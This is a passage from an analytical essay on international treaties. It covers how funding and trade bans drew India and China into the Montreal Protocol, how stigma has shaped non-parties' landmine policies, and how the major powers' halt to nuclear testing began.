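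For the parties, though, the limit was dangerously high. India and China had about two billion people between them, so they could have used 600,000 tonnes a year without exceeding it. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told the London meeting that the existing parties accounted for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Halving their use would have cut it by a little over 500,000 tonnes. India and China could have offset that entire cut while complying with the protocol, and as non-parties they would have had no limit.

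This is a ceiling, not a forecast. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 production of CFCs even if all four complied. That looks too high, because the four had about 2.3 billion people and the per-person limit would have held them to some 700,000 tonnes. But much less growth than that would have undone most of the parties' work.

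Persuading India and China to sign the original text would therefore have achieved little for at least ten years. The parties needed the two countries to skip CFCs, or at least to build fewer factories that used them, and a delay gave neither country a reason to do so. Tolba said that such countries needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase".

### The Multilateral Fund

China had already proposed a way to pay for this. In March 1989 Liu Ming-pu, a senior environmental official, asked for a fund financed by the main producers in developed countries and a fairer formula for consumption limits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs*. The parties agreed in London the following year to create a fund, which began work in January 1991.

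Parties that do not qualify under Article 5 pay for the Multilateral Fund. Their shares follow the scale the United Nations uses for its budget, except that no country pays more than 25 per cent. For 1991 the parties assigned the United States $13.3 million, Japan $7.1 million and the Soviet Union $6.3 million. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also had to contribute, because they used too much of the chemicals to qualify under Article 5.

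The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the costs a company would not have had without the protocol. In an invented example, an Indian company makes refrigerators with CFCs, and equipment for a substitute costs $900,000. The company would have spent $400,000 on replacing old machinery anyway, so only $500,000 is incremental. A patent licence and retraining cost another $200,000, and the substitute adds $100,000 to the company's running costs for the period the Fund covers. The total incremental cost is $800,000. The list of eligible costs adopted in London includes all of these kinds of expense.

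Including patents and royalties partly settled the dispute over technology. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the meeting, told parliament that governments could not guarantee transfers of technology they did not own, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates. They could, however, pay for licences. In the London amendment, the parties promised only to take every practicable step to transfer the best available technology, so Pfluger overstates it in saying that it required rich countries to do so.

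The word "agreed" also limits what a government can claim. India asked for $250 million to stop producing CFCs, and the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million. After four years of argument, India got $82 million over ten years, to be shared among four manufacturers, as Down To Earth reported in *To fix the hole* (2000).

A committee of fourteen governments, seven donors and seven recipients, oversees the spending. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so either group can block it. The United States had wanted a permanent seat because it would pay a quarter of the money, a demand that Malaysia's delegate denounced as "environmental colonialism". Under the final rules, each group chooses its own members, though the United States sat on the first committee.

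The London amendment also changed how the parties voted on stricter limits. Under the 1987 text, tightening the limits needed the votes of two thirds of the parties, representing at least half of all consumption, which favoured the heaviest users. The amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. India and China could therefore expect developing countries as a group to be able to block stricter limits.

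The developing countries that received money from the Fund cared about their position in it. India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row* reports that they walked out of a meeting in July 1992 after Britain and the Netherlands suggested merging the Fund with the World Bank's environment facility.

Newspapers reported in 1990 that the Fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years. Only $160 million of that was a firm promise, with up to $80 million more "when more countries become Parties". The text did not name India or China, but later decisions leave little doubt that the parties meant them. China joined five days before the parties met in Nairobi in 1991, and at that meeting they raised the total by $40 million, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). In November 1992, five months after India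 joined, they set contributions for 1993 at $113.34 million, up from the $53.33 million a year originally planned. If they had spread the increase for China evenly over 1992 and 1993, it would account for $20 million of the 1993 rise, and the other $40 million was presumably for India.

By about 1999 the Fund had disbursed $876 million to 110 developing countries, according to India Environment Portal's *Ozone protection*. China was the largest recipient in the 1990s and India the second largest. Contributions have since passed $4 billion, partly because the parties have agreed to control more chemicals.

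### What persuaded them

At the end of the London meeting, Gandhi said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and China's delegate both promised to recommend it to their governments. Pfluger dates both countries' signatures to June 1990, but they made only these promises then. China joined a year later and India two years later.

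Gandhi was more specific that August in written answers to the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of India's parliament. She said that joining would cost the government nothing, though manufacturers and users might have expenses, and that the Fund was expected to cover the incremental costs of switching. India had argued that developing countries' compliance should depend on money and technology, and she thought the meeting had largely accepted this. In Nairobi, China's delegate mentioned financial support for developing countries when he explained his government's decision to join.

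None of these statements mentions the trade bans, but that is only weak evidence that the bans didn't matter. A minister whose critics at home were already complaining of "green imperialism" had good reason not to say that foreign pressure had influenced her. Pfluger concludes from earlier studies that payments were the main factor for both countries, and that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions.

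China's industries offer better evidence of how the two incentives worked together. Foreign customers were already pushing its refrigerator exporters to switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals, but its foam makers sold mainly to domestic customers, who were not asking for a change. According to research that Pfluger cites, money from the Fund motivated the domestic industries.

The money also created support within the Chinese government. The national environmental agency was weak and short of staff, and it stood to gain training and authority from running the Fund's projects. Chinese scientists had been pressing for action since at least 1986. India's environment ministry, by contrast, regarded the phase-out as costly and unpopular. Two thirds of Indian users were small or informal businesses, and officials did not know how to find them all. These differences probably help explain why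 India joined a year later than China, although both had been offered the same terms.

The earlier ten-country example shows how a trade ban reduces the payment needed. Stopping costs a country 6 units and gains every country, including itself, 1. Suppose a country with a large home market loses only 0.5 for each broken trade link. If eight countries have joined, each of the two outsiders would still be 1.5 worse off by joining, so the ban alone does not bring it in. A payment slightly above 1.5 would persuade one of them, and the last would then need only slightly more than 0.5. Without the ban, each would need more than 5.

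The bans alone had not brought in India or China by 1990. But they had not been fully tested, because the ban on products containing CFCs, which would have put much more pressure on Chinese exporters, was still three years away. Payments alone could probably have brought both countries in, because the Fund promised to cover all agreed costs. Without the bans, though, both could have held out for more money at little risk to their trade.

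Developing countries estimated that conversion would cost them $2 billion to $7 billion, yet they accepted a Fund of at most $240 million for the first three years. They may have feared losing trade, but they also had the simpler reason that they did not need most of the money at once, because their own limits would not apply until 1999. They could also reasonably expect the parties to refill the Fund.

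### Rewarding refusal

Paying states that refuse to join may encourage others to refuse. India and China gained money, more voting power and better access to technology by holding out. Donors worried about the precedent, and the decision that created the Fund included a statement that it did not prejudge arrangements for other environmental problems.

But states that had joined earlier received the same benefits as those that had held out. Brazil, Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico were already parties in June 1990, and all four became eligible for the Fund and sat on its first committee. A country therefore gained by refusing to join only if it was large enough to change the terms for everyone, and few countries besides India and China were. Once the parties had settled the terms, a country that stayed out went without the money. Seventeen countries, most of them developing, joined in the year after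 the London meeting.

A country might also expand its use of CFCs to claim more compensation for giving them up. Article 5 encouraged this, because a developing country's cuts would start from its use in 1995 to 1997. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999) reports that in 1996 Chinese planners were still aiming for 30 per cent more refrigerators that used CFCs. At the same time, the government estimated that removing CFCs from refrigerator production would cost $260 million and asked for more help. China may simply have wanted more refrigerators, but it also had an incentive to expand its use of CFCs.

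The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was far above what China was using, so it was only a weak restraint on this. In London, the parties provided for a stronger safeguard, the power to set cut-off dates for compensation. The committee later refused to pay for converting any capacity installed after July 1995.

The Fund also had some protection against governments that took its money without meeting their obligations. Victor found that funding had become conditional on reporting baseline data. By 1995 the parties had threatened to withdraw it only once, from Mauritania, which responded almost immediately. Because the demand was modest and the country small, the case provides little evidence about whether donors could have put similar pressure on China.

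### When donors do not pay

Recipients also took a risk, because they had to change their industries while relying on other governments' promises to pay. By June 1991 the Fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53.3 million due that year. France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were among the countries that fell behind on payments in the first two years, according to India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. By October 1994, Duval reports, donors had paid $216 million of the $393 million they had pledged since 1991, and India was threatening to leave the protocol.

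The London amendment already addressed this problem by stating that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the financial help and technology that other parties provide. A country that cannot meet its limits because help has not arrived may notify the secretariat. The other parties must then consider its case at their next meeting, and they cannot use the protocol's non-compliance procedure against it before then. Notifying the secretariat was therefore safer for India than leaving the protocol, which would have ended its access to the Fund and exposed it to the trade bans.

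The United States argued that donors are not legally obliged to pay, while Duval thinks there is a very strong case that failing to pay breaches the London amendment. The shortfall turned out to be smaller than it had looked in 1994, as donors eventually paid about 88 per cent of their contributions for 1991 to 1995. The original scale had assigned 13.6 per cent of contributions to the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia, so the Soviet collapse may account for much of the missing money. Late payment was not the only cause of delay, since by October 1994 the Fund had spent just $25 million of the $216 million it had received.

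The clause protects recipients better than it protects the ozone layer. If donors fail to pay, developing countries have grounds to keep using the chemicals, and the damage harms donors along with everyone else. That gives donors a reason to pay, but each donor bears only a small part of the harm its own default causes.

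## Stigma and the end of the export trade: the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty has no equivalent of the trade penalties or the fund that helped bring South Korea, China and India into the Montreal Protocol. Its parties may not buy or sell antipersonnel mines, but they can trade in everything else with non-parties. Donors help mine survivors in non-parties such as Syria as well as in parties, so a government gains little money by joining. If the treaty has changed what the United States or China does with mines, it has done so mainly through *stigma*, disapproval that damages a government's standing even when its conduct is lawful. The treaty has also shrunk the market for mines, because the remaining manufacturers lose a customer whenever a state joins.

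### A ban without exceptions

Governments first tried to restrict mines through negotiations that included the major military powers. In May 1996 they revised a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on the laws of war whose members decide by consensus. The revised protocol allows antipersonnel mines if metal detectors can find them and if those laid outside fenced and guarded minefields destroy or deactivate themselves. No more than one in a thousand of these may still work after 120 days. Someone who finds a mine in a field can rarely tell whether it breaks these rules, because that depends on its design, when soldiers laid it and whether anyone was guarding the area.

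Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to agree on a complete ban by the end of 1997. At the final talks, in Oslo that September, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no major power had a veto. The United States asked for an exemption for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines it packages with antivehicle mines. The other governments refused, and they also barred states from joining with reservations. The United States therefore did not sign, but the treaty kept a rule that almost anyone can apply: no party may use antipersonnel mines of any design, anywhere.

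Some weapons are still hard to classify under the treaty. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists directional mines that Russia has laid in Ukraine, such as the MON series. Soldiers can detonate these mines on command, which the treaty permits, or with a tripwire, which it forbids.

Parties must report every year on their stocks and minefields. Non-parties have no such duty, though Laos filed a voluntary report in 2011 and has promised another. But the campaign's Monitor publishes annual lists of the governments that use and make mines, including non-parties. A listed government can expect to have to explain itself each year.

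The treaty can also affect a non-party's army through its allies. A party may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. Before the five recent withdrawals, every one of NATO's 32 members except the United States was a party, so American forces had to plan for allies who could not help them lay or transport antipersonnel mines. The United States removed its stocks from Italy, Norway and Spain. Germany, Japan and Britain held that mines at American bases were outside their jurisdiction, so in practice each host government decided how far the clause constrained American forces.

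### The argument that disapproval worked

Political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest case that the treaty influenced states outside it. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), which also covers the International Criminal Court, he asks whether a treaty can change what counts as acceptable conduct when the strongest states reject it. He argues that it can. Besides binding its parties, a treaty gives everyone a precise public standard for judging governments, and it belongs to a wider system of law and diplomacy that the major powers already accept. The United States refused to sign the ban, but it was still a member of the United Nations and still accepted the laws of war, so its diplomats had to defend its mines to governments that had given theirs up.

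If Bower is right, non-parties should gradually behave more like parties and change how they justify their conduct. A government that regards mines as ordinary weapons has no reason to deny using them or to plead special circumstances. Bower finds both kinds of change among non-parties and examines American policy in the most detail.

More recent statements fit the second prediction. When the General Assembly voted on the treaty in 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea all said they supported its humanitarian aims but could not join because of their particular security needs, according to the Monitor. Non-parties also point to their enemies' use of mines to discredit them. Myanmar's military, which lays mines itself, often blames its opponents' mines for killing and injuring civilians. In July 2024 South Korea, which makes antipersonnel mines itself, used loudspeakers at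 the border to draw attention to the mines North Korea was laying.

However, such statements may show that a government expects disapproval, but not that it will give up anything to avoid it. Iran expressed support for the treaty's aims in November 2024, during the same months that its Revolutionary Guards were reportedly laying mines along the borders with Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Campaigners also influence governments through praise. Margarita Petrova argues in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019), a study of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, that praise can be as important as shaming, especially while a rule is still new. A government can hardly be ashamed of breaking a rule that doesn't exist yet, but it may like to be known for acting first. This fits the early 1990s, when the United States, France, Belgium and Canada each took steps that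 campaigners could hold up to the others as examples. Praise has less to offer a holdout once most states have joined, because a state that gives up mines that late is no longer a leader.

Bower was arguing against realists, who believe that international rules reflect the interests of the strongest states and that armies will ignore any other rules when it matters. A separate doubt comes from George Downs and his colleagues, who suspected that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. The same could be true of outsiders who comply without promising. If armies had stopped valuing mines, both groups would have used fewer of them even without a treaty.

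### What non-parties do with mines

States outside the treaty have changed their conduct most in the export trade. Nine of them, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, declared formal moratoria on exporting antipersonnel mines, and since the mid-1990s the known trade has consisted mostly of small, unacknowledged shipments. The treaty did not start this change, since most of the moratoria began before it opened for signature and the General Assembly had called for them in 1993.

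But the treaty helps explain why exports did not resume after governments changed. Of the 35 states still outside it, 15 either make antipersonnel mines or have kept the option to do so. That leaves about twenty possible customers, including Micronesia and Mongolia. Companies that depended on foreign buyers therefore had little reason to keep making mines, while those that supplied their own country's army lost no business. China's domestic market had similarly protected its refrigerator makers from the Montreal Protocol's trade bans.

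The moratoria are now less secure. Iran has recently advertised antipersonnel mines for export, and the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Officials in Poland, a NATO member, have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ending exports also does little to stop an army or armed group that can make its own mines. The Monitor cites a March 2024 advertisement for mines that cost 100 hryvnia (about $2.50) each in an order of a thousand. Improvised mines caused 2,077 of the casualties recorded in 2024, more than any other kind. At least 70 armed groups have promised since 1997 to stop using antipersonnel mines, but the Monitor found no new promises between January 2024 and October 2025.

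Production has fallen too. More than fifty states have made antipersonnel mines, and about forty have stopped, including four, Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, that were outside the treaty when they stopped. But the Monitor's list of remaining producers grew from 12 in 2025 to 15 in 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that five of these appear to be active, up from four, with Poland the addition. Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have also said they intend to develop or acquire mines.

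The longer list therefore seems to reflect departures from the treaty more than a change among the older holdouts, since the same four of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, were active producers in both years. The other eight, including China, Pakistan and Vietnam, may have left their factories idle because of the stigma, because they have no foreign buyers, or because their armies already have enough mines.

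Stockpile figures are weak evidence that the treaty influenced states outside it. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million mines, but the largest known stocks belong to non-parties. DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* gives a total in the millions for all states. Estimates for non-parties have fallen sharply since the 1990s, but some of the drop comes from correcting earlier estimates. Analysts long believed that China had 110 million mines, until Chinese officials said in 2014 that the number was below five million. The lower figure may be right, but it doesn't show that China destroyed more than 100 million mines.

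The Monitor identified only four of the 31 non-parties as having laid new antipersonnel mines between mid-2024 and October 2025: Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. This is weak evidence of restraint by the other 27, because most of them were not fighting a ground war. Among those that were, Israel is the best candidate for restraint, because it fought in Gaza and Lebanon during these months and the Monitor recorded no new use by its forces. But Israel was mostly attacking, and mines are mainly useful for holding ground, so it may have had little need for them.

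### Thirty years of votes

The General Assembly has voted every year since 1997 on a resolution that supports the treaty and asks all states to join. The resolution is not binding, so a government gives up very little by supporting it, and non-parties can use their vote to express approval without joining.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
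| 1997 | 142 | 0 | 18 | 89% |
| 2000 | 143 | 0 | 22 | 87% |
| 2012 | 165 | 0 | 19 | 90% |
| 2022 | 167 | 0 | 17 | 91% |
| 2024 | 173 | 1 | 14 | 92% |

The share of votes in favour rose by only about three percentage points between 1997 and 2024. The number rose from 142 to 173 mainly because 28 more states voted, in part because the United Nations had gained members. The treaty had broad support from the beginning, but about a dozen governments, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States, have withheld their support almost every year since.

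Votes from non-parties are more informative. In December 2024 the treaty had 164 parties, 160 of them members of the United Nations, so at least 13 of the 173 votes in favour came from states outside the treaty. China has voted in favour since 2005. Singapore also voted in favour in 2024, but insisted that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban could be counterproductive.

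A vote for the resolution is sometimes a step towards joining the treaty. The Monitor names 13 countries that joined after supporting the resolution for several years, including Oman, Sri Lanka and Türkiye. Estonia and Finland are also among the 13, but both supported the resolution right up until they decided to leave the treaty, so the vote is not a reliable guide to what a government will do when it feels threatened.

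In 2023 one state voted against the resolution, the first ever to do so, and in 2024 Russia cast the only vote against it. For the 26 years before 2023, even governments that used mines had preferred to abstain, which suggests that they saw some disadvantage in opposing the ban openly. By 2024 that disadvantage evidently no longer deterred Russia.

### American policy since 1992

The United States is the most useful test of Bower's argument, because it debated its policy in public and changed it repeatedly. In October 1992 Congress, led by Senator Patrick Leahy, halted exports of antipersonnel mines for a year, and it later renewed the halt. Six organisations founded the international campaign against mines that same month, so neither the campaign nor the treaty can explain the American decision. If anything, the decision helped the campaign, because campaigners could point to an American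 law when they asked other governments to stop exporting.

President Bill Clinton went further in 1994 and told the General Assembly that the world should eventually eliminate antipersonnel mines. But when the Oslo negotiators refused his conditions in September 1997, he would not sign. American commanders considered the mines necessary in Korea, and campaigners could not change their minds. Clinton still promised to end the use of the mines outside Korea by 2003, and to aim for alternatives there by 2006. He had rejected the treaty but set deadlines for doing most of what it required, which is the kind of influence Bower describes.

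In 2004 George W. Bush abandoned the aim of joining the treaty. His administration promised that after 2010 the United States would stop using persistent mines, which stay dangerous until someone sets them off or removes them. It kept mines that destroy or deactivate themselves and allowed their use anywhere. This policy addressed the complaint that mines kill farmers and children for decades, but it rejected the treaty's principle that every antipersonnel mine is unacceptable. The rule the United States proposed was close to that of the 1996 protocol, and few governments adopted it as a substitute for the ban.

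American policy came closest to the treaty under Barack Obama. In June 2014 American diplomats told the treaty's review conference in Mozambique that the United States would no longer produce or acquire antipersonnel mines. In September the administration gave up using them outside the Korean peninsula and promised to destroy the stocks it did not need there. That the United States reported to the conference on its progress towards obligations it had never accepted suggests that the treaty had influence. But the limits on production and use ruled out things the United States was already not doing. It had not made antipersonnel mines since 1997 and, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, had not used them since the Gulf War of 1991.

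The Trump administration lifted these limits in January 2020 and allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances, although none is known to have done so. Joe Biden restored the limits in June 2022 and, borrowing the treaty's language, promised that outside Korea the United States would not "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to do what the Ottawa Convention prohibits. The United States thus adopted the treaty's rule against helping others break the ban, although it had never accepted the ban itself.

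Biden broke that promise on 20 November 2024, when his administration announced that it was sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. It announced another shipment on 2 December. American officials said that Russian infantry were now leading attacks on foot, and that these mines would become inactive within days or weeks. Ukraine was a party to the Mine Ban Treaty and could not lawfully accept them. According to the Monitor, the decision seems to have reversed an export moratorium that had lasted 32 years under presidents of both parties. The moratorium was the most durable part of American landmine policy, possibly because Congress had written it into law, but the administration dropped it once an ally was at risk of losing ground.

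Campaigners at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia demonstrated against the transfer within a week, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The Monitor calls other governments' public response to that year's setbacks, including Ukraine's acquisition of American mines, "relatively muted". Most of the treaty's European parties were supporting Ukraine, so condemning the shipments would have meant criticising a friend while it was being invaded. Few governments were willing to express the disapproval on which stigma depends.

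In December 2025 the second Trump administration lifted the ban on use outside Korea. There are unconfirmed reports that American forces scattered antivehicle mines in Iran the following March, though The National notes that the 2026 Monitor lists the United States only as "possibly" having used mines. The mines shown in pictures appear to come from the GATOR system. A standard GATOR bomb holds 72 antivehicle mines and 22 antipersonnel mines, so if the reports are true, antipersonnel mines may also have fallen. Even unconfirmed, the reports are some evidence of a greater readiness to scatter mines.

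From 2014 on, every change in American limits on use reversed the policy of a president from the other party. This suggests that the stigma works largely through domestic politics and affects one party's voters and officials more than the other's. The treaty shaped what Democratic administrations promised but gave them no way to bind their successors. The long halt to exports is the strongest example of the United States giving up something it still wanted, but it began five years before the treaty.

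### Two quiet holdouts and two that kept laying mines

China and India look like examples of successful restraint. Both have moratoria on exports and are parties to the 1996 protocol, and neither government appears on the Monitor's recent lists of users. China votes for the treaty every year and has helped other countries clear mines. India abstains and still produces mines.

The recent restraint of India and China may reflect a lack of major ground wars more than the stigma of the treaty. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India expected war with Pakistan and laid an estimated two million mines along the border. By then the treaty had been in force for more than two years, and India's export moratorium for longer. Indian soldiers spent years removing the mines, and some died doing it. India has not laid mines on that scale since, but it has not prepared for another long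 ground war with Pakistan. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days, mainly with aircraft, missiles and drones. China has not fought a land war since its clashes on the Vietnamese border ended around 1990. Neither country's recent record shows what it would do if it expected an invasion.

The treaty has not visibly restrained Russia in Ukraine, where mines are useful to it. The Monitor has identified at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russian forces have used there since February 2022. Some date from the Soviet period, but the POM-3 first appeared in public at Russian exercises in 2021, more than twenty years after the ban took effect. Rockets or trucks scatter the POM-3, and it explodes when it senses footsteps. In Kherson, Russian soldiers have dropped small plastic PFM-1 mines from drones into residential areas, sometimes in plastic bags, possibly to disguise them.

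Myanmar's army has used antipersonnel mines every year since the Monitor's first report in 1999. Myanmar's recorded casualties doubled to 2,029 in 2024 and were 1,891 in 2025, the most of any country for the third year running. Almost two thirds of its townships now have some contamination, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The groups fighting the army also use mines widely, so the government is not responsible for all of the casualties and contamination.

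War is the most obvious difference between Russia and Myanmar and the quieter holdouts, but their standing abroad also matters. By 2022 Myanmar's generals were already under sanctions for seizing power and killing civilians, and many governments soon imposed much harsher ones on Russia for invading Ukraine. Criticism of their mines added little to that pressure. Both countries also make their own mines, so the collapse of the export trade did not affect them. A government that cares about its reputation, answers to voters and fights beside allies who have accepted the ban has much more to lose. The United States fits that description far better than Russia or Myanmar, and its policy has moved much further.

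### Whether armies had stopped needing mines

*Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, supports the suspicion that states gave up a weapon they hardly valued. It reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. The Red Cross was campaigning for a ban, which is a reason for caution, but a 2002 review by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, reached a similar result. American forces had laid nearly 118,000 mines of all types in the Gulf War, and the armed services could provide no evidence that these had killed or injured enemy soldiers or restricted their movements. Some commanders had been reluctant to use mines because they feared slowing or killing their own troops.

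More recently, some soldiers in small countries next to Russia said much the same. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued that antipersonnel mines do little against mechanised infantry and that guarding minefields day and night would take too many people in peacetime. He said more modern weapons could have the same effect or a stronger one. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as critical, but both countries have since left the treaty.

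Armies could instead use weapons that the treaty allows, such as antivehicle mines, artillery, or explosives that a soldier sets off after seeing the target. The US Army developed a system called Spider, in which sensors alert an operator who decides whether to fire. At the Army's request, early designs included an override that would have let the weapon explode without an operator. Campaigners and members of Congress objected to the override on the same grounds as the treaty's ban, and the Army then adopted a version that always needs an operator.

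The treaty may have made its own demands easier to meet by encouraging the development of alternatives such as Spider, so the availability of alternatives cannot simply count as evidence against its influence. The United States spent heavily on replacements partly because Clinton had promised to find them, just as limits on CFCs had given DuPont a reason to sell substitutes. Most armies, though, already had artillery and command-fired explosives, so the effect was probably much smaller than for ozone.

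Recent events support the sceptics. In 2023 dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south, and many officers concluded that mines were more valuable than they had thought. Within three years the United States had sent antipersonnel mines abroad and lifted its own limits on using them, and five states had left the treaty. If stigma had been the main reason for restraint, restraint should have held up better when armies came to value mines more. The stigma did have some force before then, because the United States had to reverse published policies and make excuses for doing so, but it seems to have changed decisions mainly where armies saw little to lose by giving up mines.

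The United States and South Korea believed they had most to lose from a ban in Korea. Seoul is about fifty kilometres from the border, and American and South Korean planners wanted mines to delay a sudden attack by a very large army. Clinton refused to sign the treaty because of Korea, and Obama and Biden both kept an exception for it while accepting almost all the other terms. South Korea abstains from General Assembly votes on the ban and still makes antipersonnel mines. Military opinion was never unanimous. James Hollingsworth, a retired general who had commanded American and South Korean troops there in the 1970s, said that the defence did not depend on these mines. Both governments have chosen not to test his opinion, despite three decades of disapproval.

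North Korea has been laying more mines since late 2023 on its borders with South Korea and China. Those on the Chinese border also stop people from escaping. Several of its soldiers have died in explosions while laying mines, but the work has continued. The one clear reduction in mines in Korea came from a September 2018 military agreement between the two governments, under which both sides cleared mines at Arrowhead Hill, a former battlefield inside the demilitarised zone. Relations later collapsed, and North Korea is now reported to have laid new mines on the same hill.

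## Restraint conditional on the restraint of others: the halt to nuclear tests

The two Korean armies cleared mines from Arrowhead Hill in 2018, each on the understanding that the other would do the same. The major powers' halt to nuclear testing rests on a similar understanding. No treaty in force bars the United States, Russia or China from testing. Each stopped separately in the 1990s, and each has since had reason to expect that if it resumed testing, the others would too.

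### How the halt began

Mikhail Gorbachev first tried a unilateral halt to nuclear tests, stopping Soviet testing in August 1985 and inviting the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after eighteen months.

The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reports that it consisted of eight charges with a total force of 70 kilotons, four to five times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A year later Gorbachev announced a second unilateral halt to testing, to last one year. He was under pressure from a protest movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out most of its tests.

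This time the United States responded. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* describes how campaigners used the Soviet announcement to persuade members of both parties in Congress to propose a matching American halt. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed the measure in October 1992 because it was part of a larger spending bill. The law stopped American tests for nine months and allowed a small number after that. From the end of September 1996, it prohibited all American tests unless a foreign state tested.

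Britain tested its weapons at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop too. The tower for Icecap, a joint test that was nearly ready when the law took effect, still stands there. France had declared its own moratorium in April 1992.

Bush promised to have the law repealed but lost the election a month later. In July 1993 Bill Clinton extended the moratorium and decided to negotiate a worldwide ban. He warned that if another country tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested that October. Clinton ordered the preparations but went no further, and he later extended the moratorium again. Between the start of the American moratorium and July 1996, China carried out seven tests and France six. The United States, Russia and Britain did not test in response.

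### The bargain of 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return these five promise to pursue disarmament. The preamble mentions an end to all nuclear tests among the treaty's aims. Because the treaty had an initial term of 25 years, its members had to decide in 1995 how long to extend it.

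The five nuclear powers wanted to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The other members would then lose the leverage of being able to let it lapse, and many wanted something in return. The Arms Control Association believes that the five powers' support for a test ban gave them bargaining power and contributed to the decision to extend the treaty. On 11 May 1995 the members made it permanent. They also adopted a programme of disarmament measures that called for a finished test ban treaty by the end of 1996 and "utmost restraint" in the meantime.

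The extension was irreversible, so only the nuclear powers could still break their side of this bargain. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end its moratorium with a final series of up to eight tests in the Pacific. He said France needed them to confirm the design of a new warhead and to collect data, so that it could later rely on computer simulation.

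The reaction was fierce, particularly in Australia and New Zealand. Shoppers boycotted French wine, and rioters in Tahiti burned part of the airport. France carried out six of its eight planned tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped and dismantled its test sites. Chirac said France had the data it needed, though the protests may have helped persuade him to cancel the last two.

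The French series also influenced the treaty. The nuclear powers had been arguing about whether a ban should allow very small explosions. In August 1995, under heavy criticism, France endorsed a ban on explosions of any size, and Clinton did the same a day later. The treaty therefore prohibits even *hydronuclear* tests, in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself but releases very little energy. It allows *subcritical* experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

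China tested in June 1996 and said that it would test once more before joining a moratorium. It carried out that last test on 29 July and announced that it was halting tests the next day, when the negotiations in Geneva were nearly over.

The negotiating forum in Geneva decides by consensus, and India refused to agree to the treaty. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to disarm by a fixed date, and complained that the treaty would let them keep improving their weapons in laboratories. According to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, the negotiations ended on 9 August without unanimity. Australia then took the text, with 127 co-sponsors, to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. All five nuclear powers signed the treaty on the day it opened.

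Russia, China and Britain had insisted that the treaty should not take effect without India, Pakistan and Israel, which led to the rule that all 44 Annex 2 states must ratify it first. None of the powers wanted to give up testing permanently while a possible rival remained free to test, so the rule made the treaty, like the moratoria, conditional on the restraint of others.

### The states that tested after 1996

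India carried out five explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, its first since 1974. The treaty may have hastened them, because it allowed the states that had ratified it to meet from September 1999 to discuss how to bring it into force, and Indian strategists expected pressure to sign to grow before then. France and China had also hurried to test before a ban could prevent it, much as companies seem to have produced extra CFCs before the Montreal Protocol.

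Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister repeatedly and offered him aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not answer India's tests with its own. Pakistan tested anyway on 28 and 30 May. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions on both countries, but lifted most of them within a few years.

Both countries then stopped testing. That September, India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the General Assembly that India had "already accepted the basic obligation of the CTBT" by declaring a moratorium, and was willing to make the commitment legally binding. Pakistan said it would not be the first in the region to resume testing.

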